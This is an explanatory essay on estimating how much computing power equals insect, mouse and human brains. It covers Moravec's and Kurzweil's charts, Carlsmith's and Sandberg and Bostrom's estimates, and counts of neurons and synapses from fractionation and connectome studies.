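# Comparing the computing power of chips with insect, mouse and human brains

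## Neurons, synapses, spikes and operations per second

Brains have no rating in operations per second as computers do, so researchers who want to compare the two estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work. They then compare that estimate with the speed of a machine whose price is known. The best-known result is a chart of computing power per $1,000 by year, usually from 1900 into the present century. The dots for individual machines rise past levels with labels such as "insect", "mouse" and "human". Readers can see where the dots cross each level to find the year when $1,000 of hardware matched, or should match, that animal's brain.

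Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He chose a price of $1,000 because a humanlike machine makes economic sense only once it costs less than a human. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) drew a similar curve through 49 machines and extended it to the end of the twenty-first century. The two curves are not fully independent, because the sources for the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include Moravec's data.

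The curve is fairly uncontroversial because it rests on the recorded speeds and prices of real machines. The animal labels are less settled. In *Singularity missed*, a blog post critical of Kurzweil's forecasts, Piekniewski (2024) accepts the growth in computing but objects to the labels, because people who use the chart seldom ask whether brains belong on it at all. Answering that question requires knowing first how to read the axis, and then what a neuron and a chip each do.

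### Powers of ten and logarithmic axes

This section writes large numbers as powers of ten, in which the raised figure, or exponent, is the number of zeros after the 1. A thousand is 10³, a million 10⁶, a billion 10⁹, a trillion 10¹² and a million billion 10¹⁵. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, so a thousand machines that each do a billion operations per second together do 10³ × 10⁹ = 10¹² operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. An estimate that runs from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ spans three orders of magnitude, so its high end is a thousand times its low end.

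A chart covering a century of computing needs a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. On an ordinary axis 30 centimetres tall, running from zero to a billion operations per second, a machine that did a million would sit only 0.3 millimetres above the baseline. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, running from 1 to a billion, it would sit 20 centimetres up. In Moravec (1998), the main divisions on the vertical axis of *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* each stand for a thousandfold increase.

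Growth with a fixed doubling time appears as a straight line on such an axis, and an upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter. Both men found an upward bend. Moravec estimated that the doubling time fell from two years in the period after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

A logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small. If the label for a mouse brain is set ten times too low, and computing power per dollar doubles every year, the date when the curve crosses it moves by only about 3.3 years. Kurzweil argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude therefore shift the dates by relatively few years. The arithmetic is right, but the shift is small only while the doubling time stays short. If doubling takes two years, a tenfold error shifts the date by 6.6 years and a thousandfold error by 20. The argument also doesn't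 help someone judge whether a particular chip is powerful enough today.

### How a neuron signals

A neuron is a cell specialised for receiving and sending signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides a typical neuron into three parts. The soma is the main body of the cell. Dendrites branch from the soma and take in signals from other neurons. The axon, a long thin extension, carries signals away and splits at its far end into many terminals. Each terminal meets another cell at a junction called a synapse.

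Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second before falling back. This jump is the spike, and it travels down the axon to the terminals. To a first approximation, a spike is all-or-nothing, so a stronger input causes an earlier spike or more spikes, but not a bigger one.

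At the synapse, the signal becomes chemical. The spike lets calcium into the terminal, which can cause small sacs to release a neurotransmitter, a substance that drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. The receptors open channels that shift the cell's voltage, towards the threshold at an excitatory synapse and away from it at an inhibitory one. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates count these events.

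Some synapses are much stronger than others. Modellers usually represent each synapse's strength with one number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size of the voltage change that a spike will cause. The weight is an expected value because a spike triggers neurotransmitter release only some of the time, less than 10 per cent at some terminals and more than 90 per cent at others. Weights also change with the past activity of the two cells, over various timescales. This change, called synaptic plasticity, is a large part of how brains learn.

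Brains also signal in ways that this textbook account leaves out. Neurons release neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of cells, and some of their chemical signals spread through the space between cells or through the blood. Glia, the non-neuronal cells that biologists long thought did mostly maintenance, may also take part in processing. At electrical synapses, channels called gap junctions connect two cells directly, so current passes quickly and in both directions without a neurotransmitter. Carlsmith's list also includes the electric fields that active neurons impose on their neighbours, and blood flow.

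*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains in software, describes the functional importance of gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators as still poorly understood. A signal's importance is also a separate question from how much computing power it takes to imitate. A slow chemical signal, for example, could be essential to an animal's behaviour and still require very few operations per second.

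Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith could still write in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models, with simulated bodies, that reproduce specific behaviours. Most such maps come from electron microscopes, which record very little about which neurotransmitters and receptors a synapse uses, and these help set its strength. A map can therefore include every connection and leave the strengths largely unknown. The obstacle has been a shortage of data on what to compute, so the lack of a full simulation doesn't show that simulating a worm takes a lot of computing power.

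### What a chip does in a second

A clock times a chip's work, and each of the chip's arithmetic circuits can finish a small calculation on every tick. If a chip had 1,000 such circuits, each completing one multiplication and one addition per tick, and its clock ticked a billion times a second, it would perform 1,000 × 2 × 10⁹, or 2 × 10¹², operations per second.

In scientific computing and AI, most operations are on floating-point numbers, which the machine stores as significant digits and an exponent, much as 3,200,000 is written 3.2 × 10⁶ in scientific notation. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The V100, a data-centre chip that Carlsmith used as a yardstick in 2020, does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This rating depends on how many bits (binary digits) each number takes. The standard format takes 32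 bits and "half precision" takes 16. Many chips do more operations per second in the shorter format, so one chip can have several correct ratings.

The rating also leaves out the time that arithmetic circuits often spend waiting for data. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and communication are always adequate, and therefore warns against concluding from the FLOP/s figures alone that a given computer could do a brain's work.

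Moravec used an older unit, MIPS (million instructions per second). An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, comparing two values or jumping to another part of the program. The number of instructions needed for each arithmetic operation varies with the machine and the program, so there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s.

A computer's power rating can depend heavily on the task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million chess positions per second on special-purpose chips. An ordinary computer of the time needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would have required 200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second. On that basis, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS. He notes in *Power and Presence* that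 for anything other than chess, the machine had only its general-purpose processors, which managed 1,000 MIPS, lower by a factor of 3,000.

Kurzweil's unit, "calculations per second", is the loosest of the three. The 2001 essay charts past machines in instructions per second but gives the brain estimate in calculations per second. It also gives a planned supercomputer's million billion calculations per second as "one billion megaflops", which treats a calculation as a FLOP. The unit's meaning then changes along the curve, because from 2000 onwards Kurzweil assumes a special kind of calculation, the updating of one connection in a neural network, and reckons it at least 100 times cheaper than a calculation on an ordinary processor of the day. Kurzweil equates a factor of 100 with about six years of progress, so dates from the later part of the curve come out roughly six years earlier than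 they would for ordinary computing.

One could try to convert all of this into FLOP/s, but Carlsmith, who collected more than a dozen earlier estimates, left them in their original units. Mixing units may be tolerable when comparing orders of magnitude, but it can by itself create a tenfold gap between two authors' estimates.

### One synapse beside one multiply-and-add

Suppose a neuron has three synapses with weights of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.3, a resting voltage set to 0, and a threshold of 1. If spikes arrive together at the two excitatory synapses, the voltage rises to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is over the threshold, so the cell spikes. If a spike also arrives at the inhibitory synapse, the total is 0.8 and the cell does not spike. A computer that imitates this cell does one addition for each spike that arrives, plus a comparison with the threshold. This is the simplest argument for counting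 a spike through a synapse as one FLOP.

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, works in a similar way. Each of its units holds a number, called its activation, which can take many values. To pass a signal along a connection, the program multiplies the sender's activation by the connection's weight and adds the product to the receiver's running total. That takes two FLOPs, though chip designers build circuits that do both in one step. A biological neuron needs no multiplication because a spike is either present or absent, and multiplying a weight by 1 leaves it unchanged.

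Whether a connection in a network does more work than a synapse depends on what an activation is compared to. If an activation corresponds to a single spike, the connection does about twice the work, because it multiplies and adds where the synapse only adds. But researchers often compare an activation to a neuron's rate of spiking. If a neuron signals the value 10 by spiking ten times in a second, the receiving synapse performs ten additions. The network conveys the same value with one multiplication and one addition, or 0.2 FLOPs for each spike it replaces. Carlsmith makes the general point that a rate takes several spikes to express, so this analogy suggests fewer than two FLOPs per spike.

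From here the step to a whole brain looks short:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

A cell with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second would need 1,000 additions per second. In a real synapse, channels take time to open and close, and the voltage change builds and fades over milliseconds. If the exact shape of that change affects when the cell spikes, one addition per spike is too few. The formula requires only that arithmetic can model what a synapse does, not that the synapse literally does arithmetic.

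### Who has made such estimates

The mathematician John von Neumann published an early estimate in 1958, based on the signals that individual neurons can take in. Moravec worked from the retina, first in 1988 and again a decade later, and Kurzweil worked mainly from connections between neurons in a series of books and essays. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what a computer would need to simulate a brain at different levels of detail, down to single molecules. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the 2020 report and compared four methods of estimation. The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues also covers whole brain emulation, for the worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human.

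## What it means for a chip to equal a brain

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Moravec seems to have estimated the computing power needed to do a human brain's work by any method, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the power needed to copy the inner workings of one particular brain. Even with the same counts of neurons and synapses, the two aims can lead to answers that differ by a factor of a million or more, so any estimate has to start with a choice between them.

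### The argument for a common scale

Anyone who puts a brain and a chip on the same axis relies on an argument with four premises:

1. A brain's contribution to behaviour is a mapping from inputs to outputs.
2. A computer can carry out that mapping.
3. Carrying it out takes some number of operations per second.
4. Makers rate and sell chips by operations per second.

As with a single synapse, the brain itself needn't do arithmetic, any more than a storm does when forecasters compute its path.

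Carlsmith illustrates the idea of a mapping with tasks that have a stated input, output and time limit. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. Another is to read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's. The time limit affects how fast the machine must be. A job of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations needs a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second if the limit is an hour, but only about 6 × 10¹² if the limit is a week.

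This way of describing a brain covers only its inputs and outputs. Carlsmith therefore sets aside consciousness, moral status and personal identity, so a chip could equal a mouse brain in this sense without feeling anything.

Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of the work behind behaviour, in reply to critics who object that the body does part of it. Seeing the behaviour still requires a body, and simulating one takes more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolate from a model of the arm muscles to estimate that a complete human body simulation would need around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. They put an environment that would convince all the senses at several times that, which they call a minuscule fraction of what the brain would need. That is true of the detailed brain models they had in mind, but it would be a large share of a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Most tests would need only much cruder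 simulations of the body and its surroundings, and a robot would need neither because it has a real body in a real environment.

### Whether a computer can do what a brain does

The claim that a computer can carry out the mapping rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis. Under this thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute any function that a physical system can. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the thesis, even if true, doesn't show that the computation is feasible. Carlsmith assumes that ordinary, non-quantum computers can perform the brain's tasks, but acknowledges that some, including the physicist Roger Penrose, have doubted it.

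Most other objections are based on some difference between brains and familiar computers. These differences tend to increase the computing power a chip would need to match a brain, without making a match impossible.

One objection is that brains are analog. The voltage inside a neuron varies continuously, whereas a digital chip stores each number with a fixed number of digits. The philosopher Maley (2022) argues that one can view the brain as literally a computer, but probably an analog one. A digital chip can't store every value of a continuous quantity, but it can store as many digits as make a difference. If random fluctuations blur a cell's voltage by a thousandth of its full range, about 1,000 levels are enough, and ten bits provide 1,024. The extra hardware that digital arithmetic needs is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith cites 4 to 8 transistors for an 8-bit multiplication in an analog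 circuit, against about 3,000 in a digital one. If brains use physical shortcuts of that kind, a chip may need many operations to reproduce each of them.

Noise and chaos limit how closely a model can track a living brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until two copies behave quite differently. A circuit of only three neurons can be chaotic, so no model could track a brain exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that brains keep working despite a good deal of internal noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise is practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have behaved. The model therefore has to match a range of plausible behaviour. Where randomness itself matters, a program can generate random numbers.

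Brains also lack a central clock like a chip's. *How the brain keeps time*, an article from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that the brain is probably too sluggish for a shared timing signal to work the same way. But a chip's clock only orders the chip's own steps. A program can store simulated time as a number, so one simulated neuron can spike at 3.1 milliseconds and another at 3.4. Updating every cell ten times as often gives finer timing but takes ten times as many operations.

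The contrast between parallel brains and serial computers is mostly out of date, as the New York Times opinion piece *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* argues. Even desktop computers run several components at once, and graphics processors run many more. Speed can also make up for a lack of parallel parts. A circuit that completes a billion operations per second can update a million slow elements in turn a thousand times a second, if each update takes one operation. This calculation ignores the time spent waiting for data.

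### From operations to a chip

Memory and arithmetic can partly replace each other, which complicates the phrase "some number of operations per second." A machine that stored the right response to every possible input would do almost no arithmetic, but it would need an impossibly large memory. By contrast, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights in a brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time-step. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory, which excludes both extremes.

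A chip has a fixed ratio of speed to memory, so one that is fast enough to simulate a brain may not have enough memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent data-centre chip from Nvidia, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes, so holding the model would take four to seven of them.

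### Enough, and the least needed

A successful estimate of the brain's computing power shows that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, but it doesn't rule out matching it with fewer. Carlsmith explains this with a comparison to bridges. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough. A better engineer might manage with 60,000, and counting the old bridge's bricks can't rule that out. If the old bridge is steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. The brain is like the steel bridge, because what it does must first be converted into FLOP/s.

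Carlsmith's range for a human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is an estimate of this kind. The minimum computing power needed to do the same tasks could be far lower. For example, a person may take a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head, and a chip does it in one operation. But for some tasks the gap may be small. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers Carlsmith consulted, expected that at least some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs them nearly as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

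Even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain does, a chip with 10¹⁴ might do the same by a better method. Only a good estimate of the minimum computing power needed could rule that out, and nobody has one.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Asking how much computing power is "equivalent" to a brain makes little sense until one says what the answer is for, just like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Carlsmith came to this view about brains and sorted the things people might mean by the question into four groups.

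In the plainest sense, a chip equals a brain if it has enough computing power to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Carlsmith thinks there is some evidence that Moravec and Kurzweil meant this, though neither is entirely clear. This sense is close to what a hardware buyer cares about. But estimating the computing power needed directly requires knowing how efficient the best possible program could be.

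A figure for a brain's computing power can also mean the power needed to perform the brain's tasks in a brain-like way. Counts of synapses and spikes are then directly relevant, but whoever makes the estimate has to decide how closely the program must resemble the brain. Few people would call a program a model of the brain if it kept only the division of labour between the two hemispheres and did everything within each by the most efficient method available.

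The same trouble arises with machines that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith gives the example of a MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. A program that runs the game "the way the chip does" could simulate every transistor, only the logic gates that transistors form, or only the larger circuits that add numbers. Each choice takes a different number of operations.

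He also checks a definition by applying it to a real chip and seeing whether it gives the chip's rating, which is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100. Simulating every transistor in a V100 would take far more than that, so a definition that requires the lowest level of detail fails.

Forecasters may care more about systems that people could find by engineering or training, since the best possible program is no use if nobody discovers it. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. Among measures based on findable systems, Carlsmith favours the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to perform the tasks will use. Anyone could measure this once such systems exist, but predicting it requires a view on which research methods will work.

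Finally, one can give the brain its own rating in operations per second, but this requires deciding what counts as an operation. Far more ion channels open and close each second than spikes arrive at synapses, so anyone who counts spikes needs to justify that choice. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, attributes the spread in published figures, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, to the choice of which events to count. Sharma adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as a yardstick for very large amounts of computing, but says it isn't a claim about what would reproduce a mind.

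Carlsmith finds another version of the machine analogy more promising. It defines the brain's computing power as the fewest FLOP/s needed to perform any useful task the brain could be programmed to do. This version passes the V100 check, since even a perfect programmer can't get more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s out of that chip. But it is unclear what counts as programming a brain. Teaching someone the piano presumably does, while rewiring their synapses one by one might be building a different device.

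None of these satisfied him. His detailed probabilities were for an admittedly somewhat arbitrary kind of brain-like model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its biological counterpart.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom make the difference between matching behaviour and copying its causes precise. They describe a system by its state x, which changes from one time-step t to the next according to a rule f. The system takes inputs I, and a second rule g turns its state into outputs O:

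x(t + 1) = f(I(t), x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the system it models, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if its internal rule is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in different ways. One works through the list and does 999 additions. The other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and needs three operations. Their outputs are identical, but neither emulates the other because their steps differ. Similarly, a chip that only has to match a brain's behaviour can use any method its programmers find, while a chip that emulates the brain has to reproduce the brain's steps.

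Emulation also has advantages. Zanichelli and colleagues, who adopt the same distinction, imagine a large language model trained on someone's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The example counts against narrow tests of behaviour more than against behaviour as a standard, because a tester could ask about childhood.

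Emulations also differ in how much they reproduce. A model at the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale produces typical brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A more demanding one shows the full range of its species' behaviour and learning. A still more demanding one reproduces an individual, so the owner of a pet mouse should be able to recognise it. The "mouse" label on a chart of computing power presumably requires only a species-level emulation.

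### The price of detail

Anyone building a brain emulation has to choose in how much detail to describe the brain's internal state. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power each level of detail would require for a human brain by multiplying the number of elements by the operations per update and the updates per second.

| Level of detail | What the model follows | Elements | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
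|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small parts of each cell | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
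| Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10²⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The spiking-network row contains an apparent slip, which Carlsmith noticed. Its three factors multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the published total.

The computing power required rises by 28 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last. Of these, 12 come from the number of elements, 3 from the work per update, and 13 from the frequency of updates. The memory required starts at 50 terabytes and grows much less, by about 13 orders of magnitude, because it doesn't depend on how often the program updates.

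Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human. If the computing power needed is proportional to the number of synapses, every exponent in the last column falls by three for a mouse. Simulating a mouse brain at the metabolome level would then need 10²² FLOP/s, 10,000 times as much as a human brain at the spiking level, so a chart that mixed the two levels could place the mouse above the human.

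The right row depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level below which the details stop mattering. One can predict what a computer's logic will do without following every current, because small variations in the currents don't affect the logic. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, since small eddies alter the large flow. If the brain has such a level, an emulation can stop there. Synapses are one candidate, because a simple rule for how signals change in strength might replace the chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no such level exists, whole brain emulation isn't feasible. A computer might still match the brain's task performance by some other method.

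Nobody has yet found this level by experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and the consensus was that it lies between the spiking network and the metabolome, which would require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Another two thought that, until researchers learned what they could leave out, the first emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes or their distribution within cells, which would require 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

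The poll is weak evidence about the computing power needed to do a brain's work. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended, and the poll concerned emulation, which is a more demanding goal. One participant, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), that the project's white paper dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. He objected that it did not explicitly address system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs, which he considered fundamental to choosing a level of detail. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the choice of biological details as a central unresolved question.

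### What a brain-equivalent figure must specify

A figure such as "10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain" can be checked or compared with another only if its author states:

- which brain it covers and how much of it, since some authors count only the cortex, while Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90 per cent of the neurons before they call a model "whole brain";
- what has to match, either a set of tasks with time limits or the internal dynamics at a named level of detail, and whether that includes learning;
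- whether the number is meant to be enough, the least possible, or a forecast of what the first working system will use;
- which events the author counted, how often they occur, and how many operations each one costs;
- the unit of computation and, for FLOP/s, the number format;
- how much memory and data transfer the author assumes;
- whether the figure covers running the system in real time or also the cost of creating it.

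## Counting neurons, synapses and spikes in insects, mice and humans

The formula for a brain's operations per second starts from synapses and the spikes that reach them, and doesn't include the number of neurons. But biologists have measured the number of neurons far better than either, and people often multiply it by synapses per neuron to get a synapse total.

### Counting nuclei

The usual way to count a brain's neurons is to dissolve the brain, using a method called the isotropic fractionator. Neurons are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, so a few thin slices can mislead, and dissolving the tissue removes this unevenness. Laboratories put preserved tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. They add a dye that sticks to DNA, count the nuclei in a small measured volume under a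 microscope, and scale up. To find what share of the cells are neurons, they add an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons. If a thousandth of the liquid holds 100,000 nuclei and 60 per cent of them take the antibody, the brain had 60 million neurons. A few types of mammalian neuron lack the protein, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which counted neurons this way in eight carnivore species, treats them as too rare to affect totals.

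In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues used this method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and got the human figure that most people now quote, 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that 8.1 billion is the spread among the four brains, not the uncertainty of the average. With so few brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. A second group counted the neurons of five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The men's brains were heavier, and a simple correction for weight would raise the women's average to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains didn't have more neurons. Although the lower count came from Lent's own group, Lent (2025) defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and recommends caution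 in using such estimates.

This dispute matters little for computing power, because the range from 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two. The neurons' location matters more, because most studies of synapses and firing rates deal with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Only about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons are there, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

Neuron counts for the mouse differ by strain. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons in C57BL/6 mice, a common laboratory strain, while earlier work using the same method found about 70 million in Swiss mice. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain cell by cell. The newest atlas of the mouse brain, which Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) describe in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological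 cell type densities*, has 70.89 million neurons, but this isn't an independent count, because they located cells in 53 brain slices and then scaled the densities to match a total from earlier work.

Because insect brains need gentler handling, Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, stained fly brains before dissolving them, to avoid losing cells. They also pooled three brains per sample, which cut the variation between samples from 25 to 8 per cent. They found an average of 199,380 neurons per fruit fly brain. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a honeybee worker and about 1,150,000 for a drone, taking the worker figure from an older count by Witthöft. Few newer counts exist to check the worker figure against. Barrett and Godfrey (2026) explain in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*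 that practical obstacles kept researchers from measuring cell numbers in most insects until they recently adopted the dissolving method.

Neuron counts vary widely among insects, so a chart that includes an "insect" brain needs to name the species. *Arthropod spatial cognition* lists a wasp with 215 brain neurons that still have a nucleus, and a cockroach with 1.2 million neurons.

### Tracing neurons through electron-microscope images

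Dissolving a brain destroys its synapses. To count synapses, researchers harden the brain, cut or mill it into layers no more than tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. People then correct errors, such as branches that the software cut short or joined to the wrong cell. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

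Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, from a female. It contains 139,255 neurons and took about 33 person-years to correct. After another round of correction on 826 of the neurons, their shapes matched the earlier versions to 99.2 per cent by volume. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Their map contains 166,691 neurons. Imaging took seven microscopes 13 months, and correction took about 44 person-years.

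These maps conflict with Raji and Potter's count. About 120,000 of the neurons in the female map have their cell bodies inside the brain (the rest only send axons into it), so Raji and Potter's figure is two-thirds too high if the map is right. It probably is, because electron microscopes also show nuclei, and Berg and colleagues found only 141,780 neuronal nuclei in the male's entire brain and nerve cord. Almost 99 per cent of these belonged to a traced and corrected neuron, so there cannot be 60,000 or more missing cells.

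Tracing every neuron in a mouse brain is still too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and their tracings harder to correct.

### Counting insect synapses in pairs

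A site that releases neurotransmitter normally faces one receiving cell in the mammalian cortex, but usually several in a fly. Dorkenwald and colleagues count each pairing of a release site with a receiving site as a separate synapse, so one release site with six receivers counts as six. The male connectome has 46 million release sites facing 312 million receiving sites, or nearly seven per release site. Either the release sites or the receiving sites could be counted as the fly's synapses.

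Pairs are the better unit for estimating computing power, because a program needs a separate addition for each receiving site a spike affects. But the choice of unit affects comparisons between species. The female fly's brain has 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre (a cube a thousandth of a millimetre on each side), while mammalian cortex has less than one, by the figures Dorkenwald and colleagues cite. If the female also has seven receivers per release site, her brain has about one release site per cubic micrometre, and most of the difference disappears.

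The fly synapse totals are also less exact than the neuron counts. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the female brain, but only 54.5 million join two of the 139,255 neurons. Most of the others have a receiving site on a fine twig that nobody has reattached to its neuron. These are presumably real, so 130 million is the better total. Dorkenwald and colleagues think the software missed more synapses than it falsely detected.

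In the male, 82 per cent of the detections were correct and the software found 81 per cent of the true synapses. About 256 million of the 312 million detections are therefore real, and the true total is about 316 million, because the false detections and missed synapses nearly cancel. The nerve cord adds only about a fifth to the neuron count, so most of the difference between the two flies' synapse counts probably comes from imaging and detection. A range of 5 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁸ covers both flies.

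A program could use fewer connections than there are synapses, since a pair of fly neurons often shares several. About 125 million of the male's synapses have both ends on traced neurons, and they form 25.6 million connections between pairs of neurons. Merging the synapses in each connection into a single weight would cut the work by a factor of about five. It would also treat every neuron as a single point, although Dorkenwald and colleagues note that separate parts of some large fly neurons work somewhat independently.

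The number of synapses in a honeybee's brain can be estimated from fly data in two ways. At the female fly's average of about 930 synapses per neuron, a worker bee's 810,000 neurons would have 8 × 10⁸ synapses. At the fly's synapse density, a bee brain of about one cubic millimetre would have 7 × 10⁹, which is probably too many because cell bodies fill part of that volume. The estimates differ by about a factor of ten, and the fly data don't show which is closer to the true number.

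### Synapses in mice and humans

Estimates of the total number of synapses in mammalian brains come from small samples. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, counted 10,460 synapses in twelve blocks of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. The count is very reliable within the blocks, at 2.1 synapses per cubic micrometre. But the blocks total 4,905 cubic micrometres, around one part in 90 million of a mouse brain's volume of about 450 cubic millimetres.

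To estimate synapse density in other regions, Santuy and colleagues used mice whose excitatory synapses carry two fluorescent proteins. A light microscope can photograph the glowing spots across an entire slice of brain. They compared the spots with true synapses in the hippocampus to calculate a conversion factor, then applied it to 113 regions. They estimated 1.4 to 1.9 synapses per cubic micrometre in the area of cortex that handles touch, but only 0.5 to 0.6 in the cortex of the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that holds more than half of a mouse's neurons.

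They describe these densities as minimums, because the method misses inhibitory synapses and any excitatory ones that lack both proteins, and can count two neighbouring synapses as one. But the conversion factor comes from a single region and may not hold elsewhere. Electron microscopy of the same touch area in young rats found just under 0.9 synapses per cubic micrometre, well below the supposed minimum for mice. Age or species might explain the difference, or the factor might be too high. Densities between 0.5 and 2 would give a mouse 2 × 10¹¹ to 9 × 10¹¹ synapses, so 10¹¹ to 10¹² is a reasonable range.

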